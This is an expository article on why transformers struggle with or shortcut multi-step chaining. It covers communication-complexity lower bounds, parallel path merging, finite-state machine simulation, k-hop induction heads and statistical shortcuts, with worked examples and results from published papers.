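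A completeness result describes a whole family of problems, some of which can be easy. Peng and colleagues use theirs to explain why language models do badly at multiplying long numbers, which they treat as an instance of circuit evaluation. But multiplication is in TC0, and its circuits have a regular pattern that a shallow circuit can use. Language models' difficulty with it must therefore come from something else, such as training. A real chaining task may also have regularities that make it much easier than the general problem.

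All these limits are asymptotic, like the TC0 bound. Peng and colleagues point out that in practice hardness often shows up in small instances, though sometimes it doesn't, as with the large logic problems that specialised software solves.

### One layer and three agents

Except for planning, the limits above depend on conjectures. Arguments from communication complexity can avoid these conjectures. Communication complexity studies how many bits several people must exchange to compute an answer when each holds part of the input and has unlimited computing power.

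Peng and colleagues use three agents. Faye knows a function f, Grace knows a function g, and Xavier knows a starting value x and wants to compute f(g(x)). For instance, if g gives each person's mother and f gives each person's profession, Xavier wants the profession of x's mother. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other.

Suppose each function maps the numbers 0 to 3 to the same range. Grace can send g(x). Faye doesn't know that value, so she doesn't know which of her four entries Xavier will need. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables for f, and it takes 8 bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages, so at least two tables share a message. If those two tables differ in their entry for 2, for example, and g(x) is 2, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.

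With n values instead of four, Faye needs n·log₂ n bits. A single attention layer gives her too few of them. At the position where the answer has to appear, each head computes a weighted average, which one can write as

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

where F and F′ are sums over the tokens that list Faye's function, and the other terms do the same for Grace and Xavier. All of Faye's information therefore has to pass through F, which is a vector of d numbers, and F′, which is a single number. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n·log₂ n, the layer must sometimes fail.

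In the example with four values, one head with d = 2 and p = 2 transmits 6 of the 8 bits needed. Peng and colleagues also prove that the error rate is at least the number of missing bits divided by 3n·log₂ n, so for random functions this layer is wrong at least one time in twelve on average. A layer of realistic size, with 96 heads of 128 numbers each and 16 bits per number, transmits about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies to it once the functions have more than about 14,000 entries.

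Grace plays a very small part in this argument. Peng and colleagues remark that the real obstacle is looking up a single value of f when the answering position doesn't yet hold the input to look up. A prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?" creates the same problem if the answer must appear at the last token. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) supports this reading. For prompts that put each key and its value in consecutive positions, it shows that a one-layer transformer that can look up values yields a protocol with one message of at most 3Hdp bits.

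The limit also doesn't depend entirely on rounding. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves a lower bound for one softmax layer with unlimited precision, including for function composition. A single number could then carry any amount of information, so the proof counts patterns of yes and no answers instead of bits, as Dooley and colleagues do.

These one-layer results have little bearing on long chains, because a second layer removes the obstacle. The first layer can fetch g(x), and the second can use it to look up f(g(x)).

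### Several layers

The argument is much harder to extend to deeper networks, because after the first layer Faye's tokens may already contain information from Grace's. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended it to deeper decoder-only transformers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. In these transformers, the usual design for language models, positions cannot attend to later ones.

Their task, L-step sequential function composition, starts from a value i₀ and applies L functions in turn. After the first step, each function takes two arguments, the previous result and one component of a query w:

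i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1})

For example, z₁ might assign each traveller to a town, and z₂ might list the next town for every combination of town and weekday. The prompt lists the functions as tables, from the last applied to the first, and ends with the starting value and the query.

L + 1 layers are enough, even in a very narrow network. Each layer needs only one head, which uses the previous result and the relevant part of w to look up the next value. Chen and colleagues prove that L layers are not enough if

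H·d·p ≤ n^(1/16^L)

where n is the length of the prompt. The left-hand side is the number of bits that one position can hold. For any fixed L, an L-layer network must therefore grow at least as fast as some power of n to solve the task, while with one more layer a power of log n is enough.

The exponent on n is only 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. Even the narrowest possible network, with one head and one number per position, needs about log₂ n bits of precision, and for two layers n^(1/256) overtakes log₂ n only at around 10⁸⁸⁸ tokens. The theorem therefore proves that the right kind of limit exists, but its constants are too weak to rule anything out for prompts that anyone could write. The conditional limits are stronger in one respect, since they also apply to networks whose width grows as n² or n³.

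#### Why the order matters

The order of the prompt forces all the chaining to wait until the last positions, which hold the query. A token in the table for z₃ cannot attend to w, which comes later, so the relevant entries cannot be identified there. A token in the table for z₂ can attend to the table for z₃, which comes earlier, but it still cannot combine its entry with the next step, because its entry gives the next town but not the weekday that selects the right entry of z₃.

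An encoder, whose positions can attend in both directions, does not have this problem. It can copy w to every position in its first layer and then join neighbouring steps into longer and longer segments. Chen and colleagues show that 2·log₂ L + 1 layers are enough for this. For 64 functions that is 13 layers, compared with 65 for their decoder construction. A decoder could also use the encoder's method if the prompt gave the query first. Every table entry could then attend to w, and the tables for later steps would still come earlier in the prompt.

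#### How the proof works

The proof assigns one player to each part of the prompt. In each round, corresponding to one layer, a player collects messages from the players earlier in the prompt. Each message is limited to about 2Hdp bits per token the receiver holds. The senders learn nothing from the exchange, because causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones.

The tables applied later are far larger than those applied earlier, so the players holding them cannot send them in full. Chen and colleagues go through the rounds one at a time, keeping a large set of possible tables that have produced exactly the same messages so far. They also ensure that the earlier functions can still lead to many different intermediate results. After L rounds, the player who must answer still cannot distinguish between many versions of z_L. Together, the possible queries and intermediate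 results reach so many entries of z_L that at least two of these versions must differ at one of them. Those two versions produce the same messages but require different answers, as two of Faye's tables did.

#### How it avoids the circuit barrier

Earlier researchers had suspected that any such proof for multi-layer transformers would first require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen and colleagues argue that this is true for encoders. They show that an encoder with 6L layers can simulate any circuit of depth L whose gates depend only on how many of their inputs are 1. A proof that 18-layer encoders need a width of at least a small power of n for some task would therefore give new lower bounds for depth-three circuits of this kind, about which very little is known.

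Their theorem avoids the barrier because it depends on causal attention, which circuits do not have. For any fixed L, the task is easy for a circuit. It lies in TC0 because a transformer with L + 1 layers solves it. The theorem shows that one missing layer can matter a great deal, but it does not identify a problem that no fixed number of layers can solve.

#### Extensions and plain chains

Later work applies the same approach to other tasks and designs. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) applies the communication model to a task called the iterated index function. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies networks that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper variant. It finds that L − 1 layers of ordinary attention cannot compose L functions at a comparable width, even with 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention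 after each of them. For L = 2, that is 4,096 extra layers.

These results involve an extra argument w, whereas each step in ordinary backward chaining depends only on the previous result. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, a comparable bound for plain multi-hop questions still appeared to be open in 2025, unless one restricts which positions the network may attend to. A lower bound for function composition also does not automatically apply to other multi-step tasks, as *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) notes for state-space models, a family of recurrent networks. One can describe any step-by-step computation as a composition of functions, but writing those functions out as tables may make the prompt exponentially longer or change the order on which the proof depends.

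## Parallel shortcuts: many steps in few layers

An encoder can apply 64 functions in 13 layers by joining neighbouring steps into longer and longer segments. This works because composing functions is associative:

(f ∘ g) ∘ h = f ∘ (g ∘ h)

Suppose we want to find the employer of the landlord of Ann's sister. We can find the sister, then her landlord, then his employer. Or, while we look for the sister, a colleague who has never heard of Ann can list the employer of every tenant's landlord, and we can then look up the sister in that list. This works because we can group the functions however we like, as long as we keep them in order. With eight functions, four people can combine neighbouring pairs at the same time, two can combine the results, and one can finish, which takes three rounds instead of eight serial steps.

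### The eight-hop example in three rounds

In the eight-hop example from S to G, each fact follows from at most one other fact. Let p(x) be the fact that x follows from, so p(G) = H and p(H) = T. Backward chaining computes p(G), then p(p(G)), and so on. Path merging computes longer jumps for every fact at once:

p²(x) = p(p(x)), p⁴(x) = p²(p²(x)), p⁸(x) = p⁴(p⁴(x))

The starting fact, S, doesn't follow from any other fact, so we set p(S) = S, and a path that reaches S stays there. The table shows which earlier fact each node's path has reached.

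| Node | From its own rule (1 hop) | After round 1 (up to 2 hops) | After round 2 (up to 4 hops) | After round 3 (up to 8 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | S | S | S | S |
| D | K | S | S | S |
| R | D | K | S | S |
| M | R | D | S | S |
| B | M | R | K | S |
| T | B | M | D | S |
| H | T | B | R | S |
| G | H | T | M | S |

In each round, every node copies the entry of the node it points to. Before round 3, G points to M and M points to S, so in round 3 G comes to point to S and the answer is yes. The five distracting rules go through the same procedure, and W, Q and X end at S while Z and V end at Y. If the first rule read "M follows from Y", M would point to Y throughout, G would reach Y in round 3, and the answer would be no.

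Each round of path merging doubles the distance, so a thousand hops take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Path merging does more work in total than walking back from G. In this example it makes 23 joins, six of them on distracting rules, while the walk needs 8 lookups. The extra joins take a transformer no additional time, because every layer processes all positions anyway.

A layer can carry out one round, because the position for G only has to attend to the position for T and copy its entry. This assumes that every position can attend to the entries it needs. In this prompt, "G follows from H" comes before "H follows from T", so in a decoder the first rule cannot attend to the second. The simplest fix is to build the table at positions after the last rule, if the prompt has enough of them.

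### A procedure without a direction

Every node in the table points towards the start only because backward pointers take less storage. Each fact has a single premise, so a backward pointer needs one slot, whereas K and R each lead to two facts and would need two slots for forward pointers. The table may look like backward chaining, but the joined segment from D to T can equally be read as "T follows from D" or as "D leads to T".

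The joins don't start at the goal either. Of the 17 joins on the chain itself, 14 build a segment that doesn't include G, and 8 of those also leave out S. A leaner version of the method makes only seven joins. It first joins neighbouring links at K, R, B and H, then joins the results at D and T, then joins the two halves at M. In a 64-hop chain, 52 of this version's 63 joins build a segment that includes neither end.

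The position for G holds H, then T, then M, then S. The later jumps depend on joins that other positions made at the same time, but someone who examined only G's position would see what looks like a backward walk that speeds up. Examining the goal's position alone therefore can't settle whether a network works backwards.

### Which segments are easy to join

Merging helps only if the description of a joined segment stays short. When each fact has a single pointer, one entry per fact is enough. If the walk back forks, a segment has to record which pairs of nodes it connects, and each join has to consider every possible midpoint. With n nodes there can be up to n² pairs, but the number of rounds is still about log₂ n.

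The number of possible situations doesn't always matter. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, but a list of 54 numbers, one for each sticker, describes the effect of any sequence of turns. Two such lists combine into a third of the same length.

Other problems lack such compact descriptions. When rules have several conditions, each round of derivation turns a set of known facts into a larger set, and the combined effect of many rounds may have no short description. In planning, the next action isn't given, so the description of a segment has to cover which situations can lead to which, and twenty on/off switches are enough to produce about a million situations.

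### Finite-state machines

Machines with few states are a natural case for merging. A semiautomaton has a finite set of states Q and moves to a new state with each input symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

where q_t is the state after step t, σ_t is the input at that step and δ is the machine's transition rule. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked how many layers a transformer needs to report the state after each of T inputs. A recurrent network can simply apply δ once per input. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

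That definition alone allows some uninteresting solutions. A wide network of constant depth can memorise the answer for every possible input sequence, and a network with √T layers can memorise the effect of √T inputs in each layer. Both need exponentially many units, so Liu and colleagues look for shortcuts whose width is at most polynomial in T and in the numbers of states and input symbols.

Their first theorem is that every semiautomaton has such a shortcut, with depth proportional to log T. Each position starts with a small table for its own input, which gives the next state for every current state. In the first round, it combines this table with the previous position's table. In later rounds, it combines the result with the one two positions back, then four, and so on. After seven rounds, the table at each of 100 positions gives the combined effect of all inputs up to that point. The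 vectors only need a length proportional to |Q|, the number of states, and the feedforward layers a width proportional to |Q|².

This method has long been used to compute running totals in parallel, as Merrill and Sabharwal note in their work on log-depth transformers. They also note that Liu and colleagues' construction needs different weights for each input length, omits residual connections and relies on special position encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal's version avoids all three limitations by repeating the same block of layers. It uses seven layers to compute quotients and remainders of small integers, which helps it route information between positions.

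#### Counters and memory units

A transformer can simulate some machines with the same number of layers for any input length T. For example, it needs only one layer to track parity, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the running counts are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, so the parities are odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. An attention head that weights all inputs so far equally gives the fraction of 1s, from which the network can recover the count. The feedforward part then looks up whether that count is odd.

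A one-bit memory is just as shallow. Its inputs are "store 0", "store 1" and "keep". The sequence "store 1, keep, keep, store 0, keep" produces the states 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each position only has to attend to the most recent "store" command and copy its value, so it can skip any number of "keep" commands.

Counters and memory units can feed one another. Suppose a toy train runs on a ring of four stations and obeys two commands, "advance" and "reverse". Counting the commands isn't enough, because "advance, reverse, advance" brings the train back to its starting station while "advance, advance, reverse" leaves it two stations away. But a parity counter can first work out which way the train faces at every moment. A second counter can then add +1 or −1 for each advance and take the remainder after division by 4. For two advances, a reversal, three advances, another reversal and a final advance,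 the sum is

1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0

so the train ends where it began. Two stages are enough for any number of commands.

By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a classic result in algebra, every finite-state machine can be broken into indivisible parts, with earlier parts feeding later ones. In solvable machines, each part is either a memory unit or a counter that wraps around after a fixed number. Liu and colleagues use this to extend the approach to every solvable semiautomaton, showing that transformers can simulate it with a depth at most proportional to |Q|²·log |Q|, which doesn't depend on T.

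The theorem's guarantee on size is much weaker, because its bound on the width of the feedforward layers grows doubly exponentially with the number of states and includes a term proportional to T. The theorem also guarantees that a decomposition exists without giving an efficient way to find it, so it doesn't establish whether training would find one.

#### A corridor with walls

For some machines, attention allows a much shallower solution than the one the general theorem gives. Suppose a walker moves left or right along a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, and stays put when a wall blocks it. From square 0, the moves right, right, right, right, left add up to 3, but the walker ends on square 2 because the wall blocks the fourth move.

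The solution is to ignore everything before the walker's last visit to a wall and add up only the moves since then. These visits can be detected from the running total of all moves. For example, when the total first reaches a value three above an earlier low, the walker must be at the right-hand wall, because the corridor is three steps long. One layer can compute the running totals and a second can find the most recent wall visit. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for a corridor of any length and any number of moves. Their construction uses an operation that takes the maximum of several values. Without it, the feedforward part has to be deeper or exponentially wide.

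#### Machines that resist

Rearranging five cups is the standard example of a machine that isn't solvable. With four cups, you can work out the arrangement in stages using only counters, the first of which tracks whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With five cups, that first counter still works, but the 60 arrangements reachable by an even number of swaps form an indivisible unit that no counter can simplify.

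Simulating a non-solvable semiautomaton is NC1-complete by Barrington's theorem. An exact parallel shortcut still exists, with depth proportional to log T for inputs of length T. Unless TC0 equals NC1, this depth must keep growing with T, so no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can simulate such a semiautomaton at every input length.

### What training finds

These theorems concern what weights could do, so Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata. Each sequence had 100 random inputs, and the networks had to output the state at every position. There were more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorised the answers.

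For every machine, at least one network reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The table gives the best and median percentages of correct states over 20 training runs for some of the machines.

| Machine | States | Best, 2 layers | Best, 6 layers | Best, 8 layers | Best, 12 layers | Median, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 86.4 |
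| Corridor of nine squares | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Train on a ring of four stations | 8 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | 12 | 35.4 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 100 | 82.6 |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 60 | 23.1 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All rearrangements of four objects | 24 | 17.6 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 98.7 | 88.1 |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 120 | 11.8 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 97.2 | 91.3 |

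The networks didn't need one layer per input, since even 16 layers are far fewer than 100 steps. But the results only partly follow the theory. The even rearrangements of five objects, which are not solvable, took seven layers to pass 99 per cent, while the even rearrangements of four, which are solvable, took ten. With all rearrangements allowed, both four and five objects took 13. Liu and colleagues suggest that labels with more possible values may give the network more information to learn from.

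The experiments could hardly have distinguished constant depth from logarithmic depth on sequences of length 100, because log₂ 100 is only about 7. Accuracy was also measured per state, so a network that scores 99 per cent makes on average one mistake per sequence and needn't have found an exact solution.

Training was unstable too. Most 12-layer runs on parity did much worse than the best one, and some lost accuracy during training. When training revealed only some of the states, transformers had trouble learning rearrangements of five objects, whereas an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, learned them at every level tested. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledged in 2026 that their theorem about finite-state machines still overestimates what transformers learn.

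In the corridor task, the attention maps resembled the theoretical solution. Some heads in the first layer weighted all earlier moves equally, as a running total requires. Heads in the fourth layer attended to the most recent visit to a wall and ignored everything before it. Liu and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence and don't claim that the networks fully implement any of their constructions.

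#### Failures on new inputs

To test how robust these solutions were, Liu and colleagues trained transformers and an LSTM on parity, using sequences of 40 inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then tested the networks on sequences with different shares of 1s. The transformers' accuracy fell steeply as this share moved away from one half, whereas the LSTM made no mistakes.

A solution based on counting would fail in this way. The feedforward part has to learn separately which counts are odd, and it can learn only from counts that occur in training. If the inputs are 40 fair coin flips, fewer than one sequence in a billion contains 38 or more 1s, but 38 is the expected count when 95 per cent of the inputs are 1s. When Liu and colleagues sorted the test sequences by their number of 1s, accuracy was worse for counts that were rare in training.

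The networks did worse on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the networks had linked the count to the position, because low counts occur mostly near the start of a training sequence. Shifting all positions by a random amount during training helped considerably on sequences with low counts.

Networks trained on sequences of 40 symbols were also much less accurate on longer ones, up to 128 symbols, both on parity and on tracking nested brackets. Randomly shifting the positions helped here too, but the networks still made mistakes.

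Liu and colleagues restored perfect accuracy in these tests with two changes. They had the transformer write down the state after each input and read it back, and they biased its attention towards recent tokens. Writing down the states alone didn't improve performance on longer inputs, because the network could ignore them and keep using its parallel method. With both changes, it learned to apply δ one step at a time, but this again takes T serial steps, so the advantage of a shallow solution is lost.

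### Retrieving a value k hops away

A chain of lookups within a text is closer to backward chaining than a semiautomaton is. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task called k-hop induction heads. For one hop, the network takes the last symbol, finds its most recent earlier occurrence and returns the symbol right after it. For more hops, it repeats this from the place where it landed. Take the string

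b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last symbol is a. Its previous occurrence is in sixth place, followed by b. The previous occurrence of that b is in fourth place, followed by c. The answer is therefore b for one hop and c for two.

Sanford and colleagues prove that a decoder can do this with

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight hops take 5 layers and a thousand take 11. One attention head per layer is enough, and the vectors need no more components for long strings than for short ones. The first two layers make the first hop, and each additional layer can double the distance, as in the table for G and S.

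Causal attention is not an obstacle here. A hop never leads to a later position, so each position can attend to any result it needs. But in Chen, Peng and Wu's sequential composition task, a decoder cannot combine the steps in advance, because the query they depend on comes last. How far a decoder can compress a chain therefore depends partly on the order of the text.

The lower bound relies on a conjecture from cluster computing that telling one large cycle from two smaller ones takes about log n rounds of communication. Sanford and colleagues show that a cluster can simulate a transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, using separate machines for the tokens and for pairs of tokens. A narrow transformer that solved the k-hop task in far fewer than log k layers would therefore let a cluster distinguish the cycles faster than the conjecture allows.

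This result applies to values of k up to about the square root of the text length, in networks whose width times number of heads stays somewhat below k. Unlike the TC0 bound, it gives a rate at which the depth has to grow. If the conjecture is true, doubling uses the fewest layers possible in such networks, up to a constant factor.

Conversely, a transformer can simulate R rounds of communication between machines in a cluster using R + 1 layers, if each machine's memory is small enough. Known cluster algorithms therefore give shallow transformers for several graph problems. For example, a transformer can find the connected parts of a network of two-way roads with depth proportional to log D, if no two connected towns are more than D roads apart.

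Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of 100 symbols, with up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled up to 8, and six handled up to 16, which matches the formula. The attention maps corresponded to intermediate results in the theoretical construction.

Recurrent networks, which generalised better on parity, are at a disadvantage on this task. According to another result in the paper, a network that reads the text once from left to right needs at least k layers or a memory that grows roughly as N/k⁶, where N is the text's length. Such a network has to compress the text as it reads, before it can determine which parts it will need. A transformer keeps every position available, so it can follow many possible chains in parallel.

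### Exact and statistical shortcuts

Researchers often use "shortcut" to mean a statistical shortcut, a rule that does well on the training data by using features that merely tend to accompany the right answer. Path merging is a different kind of shortcut because it gives the correct answer for every chain within its range.

Changing one rule in the middle of a chain can distinguish path merging from a heuristic that relies on the number of rules or the two ends of the chain. If "M follows from R" becomes "M follows from Y" in the eight-hop example, path merging changes its answer from yes to no, while a network using the heuristic would keep its answer.

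Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, gave an early demonstration that a network can learn statistical shortcuts even when it could represent an exact solution. Their generated logic problems, called SimpleLogic, had 5 to 30 possible facts and up to 120 rules. Each rule had one to three conditions, and each problem needed at most six reasoning steps.

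"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" first shows that BERT, a 12-layer encoder, has enough layers to solve every SimpleLogic problem that requires up to ten steps. The weights were set by hand so that the first layer organised the text and the later ones did forward chaining, one step per layer.

Then they made two sets of 560,000 examples, each with a different generator, held back part of each set for validation and testing, and trained BERT on the rest. One generator chose rules at random and computed the answers. The other first assigned each fact a value of true or false and then chose rules consistent with those values. Both generators could produce any problem in the collection, but with different frequencies.

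On six-step problems, where guessing would score about 50 per cent, BERT trained on the first generator's problems scored 95.5 per cent on new problems from that generator but only 57.3 per cent on problems from the second. When trained on problems from both, it scored 95.6 per cent on the mixture. Its score fell to 55.2 per cent after a slight change to the second generator added more alternative proofs.

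One cause was the number of rules. Adding rules can make more facts provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer yes. In the first generator's data, the answer was yes for about half the problems with 38 rules but for 92.7 per cent of those with 80. After Zhang and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers for each number of rules up to 80 and retrained the network, its score on the other generator's six-step problems rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent.

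This didn't remove all the statistical features. The number of given facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer, and combinations of features can predict it even better. Balancing a single combination of three such features would have required at least 55 times as much data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing every such feature from the training data is infeasible.

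They also conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but the test doesn't show that it used correlations alone. After training on the first generator, BERT correctly answered 96 per cent of the second generator's three-step problems, 90.4 per cent of its four-step problems and 75 per cent of its five-step problems. A network that chained correctly for a few steps and guessed beyond that would produce a similar decline.

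More recently, in 2026, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar trained networks on prerequisite trees. The networks relied on counting mastered concepts even where they had enough layers to evaluate the tree.

The two kinds of shortcut can overlap in practice. Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd is an exact method for parity. But a network that has learned to check only common totals gives correct answers on typical inputs and wrong ones on rare inputs, as would a network that relies on a correlation. Liu, Ash and colleagues describe such a partly learned parallel method as a statistical shortcut. Failure on unfamiliar inputs therefore shows that a network's method isn't fully general, but it doesn't show whether the network combines segments of the chain or never follows the chain.

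## Must a long correct chain be a parallel shortcut?

Suppose a network with 12 layers correctly answers questions about 40-hop chains in one forward pass. It seems that it can't have walked back from the goal hop by hop, so it must have merged segments of the chain instead. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. In one forward pass, a network with L layers can carry out only about L serial steps.
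2. Following a chain of n hops one at a time takes about n serial steps.
3. The network is right on chains for which n is well above L.
4. So it does not follow these chains one hop at a time.

This conclusion rules out a literal walk along the chain, but it doesn't yet establish an exact parallel shortcut, because the network could instead be using a heuristic that is usually right.

The two usual objections to the TC0 bound are that it is asymptotic and that its consequences for chaining depend on unproved conjectures. Neither has much force here, because none of the premises involves TC0.

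Counting layers avoids both problems, since a 12-layer network has 12 layers whatever the prompt length. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, shallow shortcuts would exist for more problems, and step-by-step chaining would be even less necessary. The conjectures matter instead for how far a shortcut can reach with a given number of layers.

### How many hops fit into one layer

The second premise is about following a chain one hop at a time, and without that condition it is false. When attention covers the whole prompt, a construction by Merrill and Sabharwal decides reachability among n nodes with a number of layers proportional to log n. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) nevertheless states as a theorem that deciding reachability over k hops takes a number of layers proportional to k, even with attention over the whole prompt. This holds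 if a mask lets each node attend only to its neighbours, because information then travels one edge per layer. The paper's experiments stop at three hops, which is too few to test the claim.

Even a network that follows the chain step by step may make more than one hop per layer. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) discuss a prompt in which John plays quarterback, the football game is on Sunday, and the question is which day John plays. The prompt doesn't link quarterback to football, so the network has to supply that link itself. In their construction, a single attention layer makes both hops. Its weights encode the link from quarterback to football, so the position for "quarterback" attends directly to the entry for "football" and copies "Sunday" from there.

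With enough memory, one layer can answer a question that spans a whole chain of stored facts. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a one-layer transformer can answer k-hop questions about N entities and R relations if its vectors have on the order of R^k · log N components, or if its feedforward part has on the order of N · R units. Vectors of that size have room to store, for each entity, the answer to every possible sequence of k relations, and a network that stores its answers this way doesn't follow a chain to retrieve them. With 20 relations and four hops, there are 160,000 such sequences.

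A lower bound in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* might seem to limit this. It covers k-hop questions about stored facts, assuming that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting entity. For some sets of relations,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where H is the number of heads, d the number of hidden units and p the number of bits per number. At a fixed width, the number of layers therefore has to grow in proportion to k. But the small GPT-2 network in the paper's experiments has 768 hidden units and 12 heads. With 16-bit numbers, the formula requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The one-layer limit that Peng and colleagues proved also applies only to functions with more entries than the layer can transmit.

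So no theorem shows that a layer of realistic size makes only one hop. But if the facts appear for the first time in the prompt, the weights can't already contain the answer, and each hop needs a new retrieval. One hop per layer is then a fair estimate, or two if a stored fact comes in between. A network could also double its reach by working from both ends of the chain and meeting in the middle. At two hops per layer from each end, 12 layers could cover 48 hops. The 40 correct hops in the opening example are therefore not conclusive evidence of a parallel shortcut, though 400 would be.

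Networks may also use fewer serial steps than they have layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the second half of the layers contributed much less than the first, and later layers showed no sign of combining intermediate results on multi-hop questions. Its own tests use short family stories, where the model might read that Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and have to infer that she is Michael's daughter. The tests vary the number of hops more systematically than the earlier work and look only at one-token answers. Their results partly disagree with the earlier ones. A chain shorter than L could therefore be too long for the layers a network actually uses.

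### What correct answers establish

Accuracy supports the third premise only if the test chains are as long as they look. Suppose a problem contains a 40-hop route from S to G, but another rule lets G follow directly from a fact two hops after S. A three-hop walk then gives the right answer, and 12 layers are enough. Test designers need to measure the shortest route, since the one they planted may be longer.

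Even when the chains are long, accuracy on a sample doesn't establish that a network is correct on every input. If a network answers 1,000 random questions without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent. We learn very little from the sample about questions that the generator rarely produces, and the transformers trained on parity failed on inputs of this sort.

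Because of this weakness, we can't conclude that a network uses an exact shortcut just because it doesn't literally walk the chain. To conclude that, we need to know whether an exact shortcut fits into L layers and whether training is likely to produce it. The weakness doesn't support the literal walk either, because a network that relies on the number of rules isn't following the chain.

### How far merging reaches

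In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal design transformers that merge segments in a number of layers proportional to log n. Their theorems also show that d layers can handle inputs of size n = 2^O(d), which grows exponentially with d.

One construction recognises regular languages. The network reads a string of n symbols and decides whether a finite-state machine would end in an accepting state. Each position starts with the effect of its own symbol. In every round, neighbouring blocks join in pairs. The later position of each pair fetches the earlier block, combines the two using a lookup table and stays active, while the earlier position drops out. With 11 symbols, the last symbol has no partner in the first round and the block of symbols 9 and 10 has none in the second. The first eight symbols form one block after three rounds. An end marker collects the unpaired blocks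 in the right order, so it finally holds the combined effect of 8 + 2 + 1 symbols. This takes

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A version that reuses the same layers in every round needs eight layers per round, because it has to work out each time which positions are still active.

The other construction decides reachability in a graph with n nodes. It has one position for every pair of nodes (i, j), which records whether a path of at most a certain length leads from i to j. It also has a position for every triple (i, k, j), which checks whether there is a path from i to k and another from k to j. One layer updates the triples and the next updates the pairs, so the path length doubles every two layers. The total is

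2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18

layers. Most of the fixed 18 go into working out which pair or triple each position represents.

| Layers | String length, as Merrill and Sabharwal give it | String length, counting only whole rounds | Nodes in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 64 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion |

The published string lengths don't include the rounding in the formula, which is needed because a network can't carry out part of a round. The graph figures are unaffected.

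Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limits for 80 layers as practically unbounded. The graph construction, however, needs n³ filler tokens for the triples, so prompt length limits the size of the graph long before depth does. A prompt of a million tokens has room for only 99 nodes, which 32 layers can already handle. A graph with 2.1 billion nodes would need about 10²⁸ tokens.

When each fact follows from at most one other, the network needs no such filler. The k-hop construction by Sanford and colleagues follows a million hops with 21 layers.

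### What training finds

All these figures describe what a network could do with suitable weights. Mozer and colleagues point out that the log-depth theorems show a solution can be constructed, not that a network can learn it.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested this with even rearrangements of five objects. After every move, the network had to report the overall arrangement, of which there are 60. They trained on 100 million sequences, using networks with 6 to 24 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. For each network, they recorded the last position at which it was still right at least 95 per cent of the time. The best runs at each depth roughly follow the line

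d = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

where d is the number of layers and n the number of moves that the network can track. By this fit, six layers can track about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310, with nearly five more layers for each doubling. At 24 layers, that is 13 moves per layer. A lookup table that applied 13 moves to the current arrangement at once would need 60¹⁴ entries, so these networks can't have been applying the moves in order, layer by layer.

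The trained networks also outperformed the construction, whose formula guarantees only 16 moves for 24 layers, so the sizes in the table are neither upper limits nor predictions.

Wider vectors helped far less. In six-layer networks, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 raised the number of moves from about 9 to about 30, or roughly seven moves per doubling. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors with several hundred trillion numbers to match the 24-layer one. This agrees with the theoretical result that the width of a fixed-depth transformer has to grow faster than every power of n unless TC0 equals NC1.

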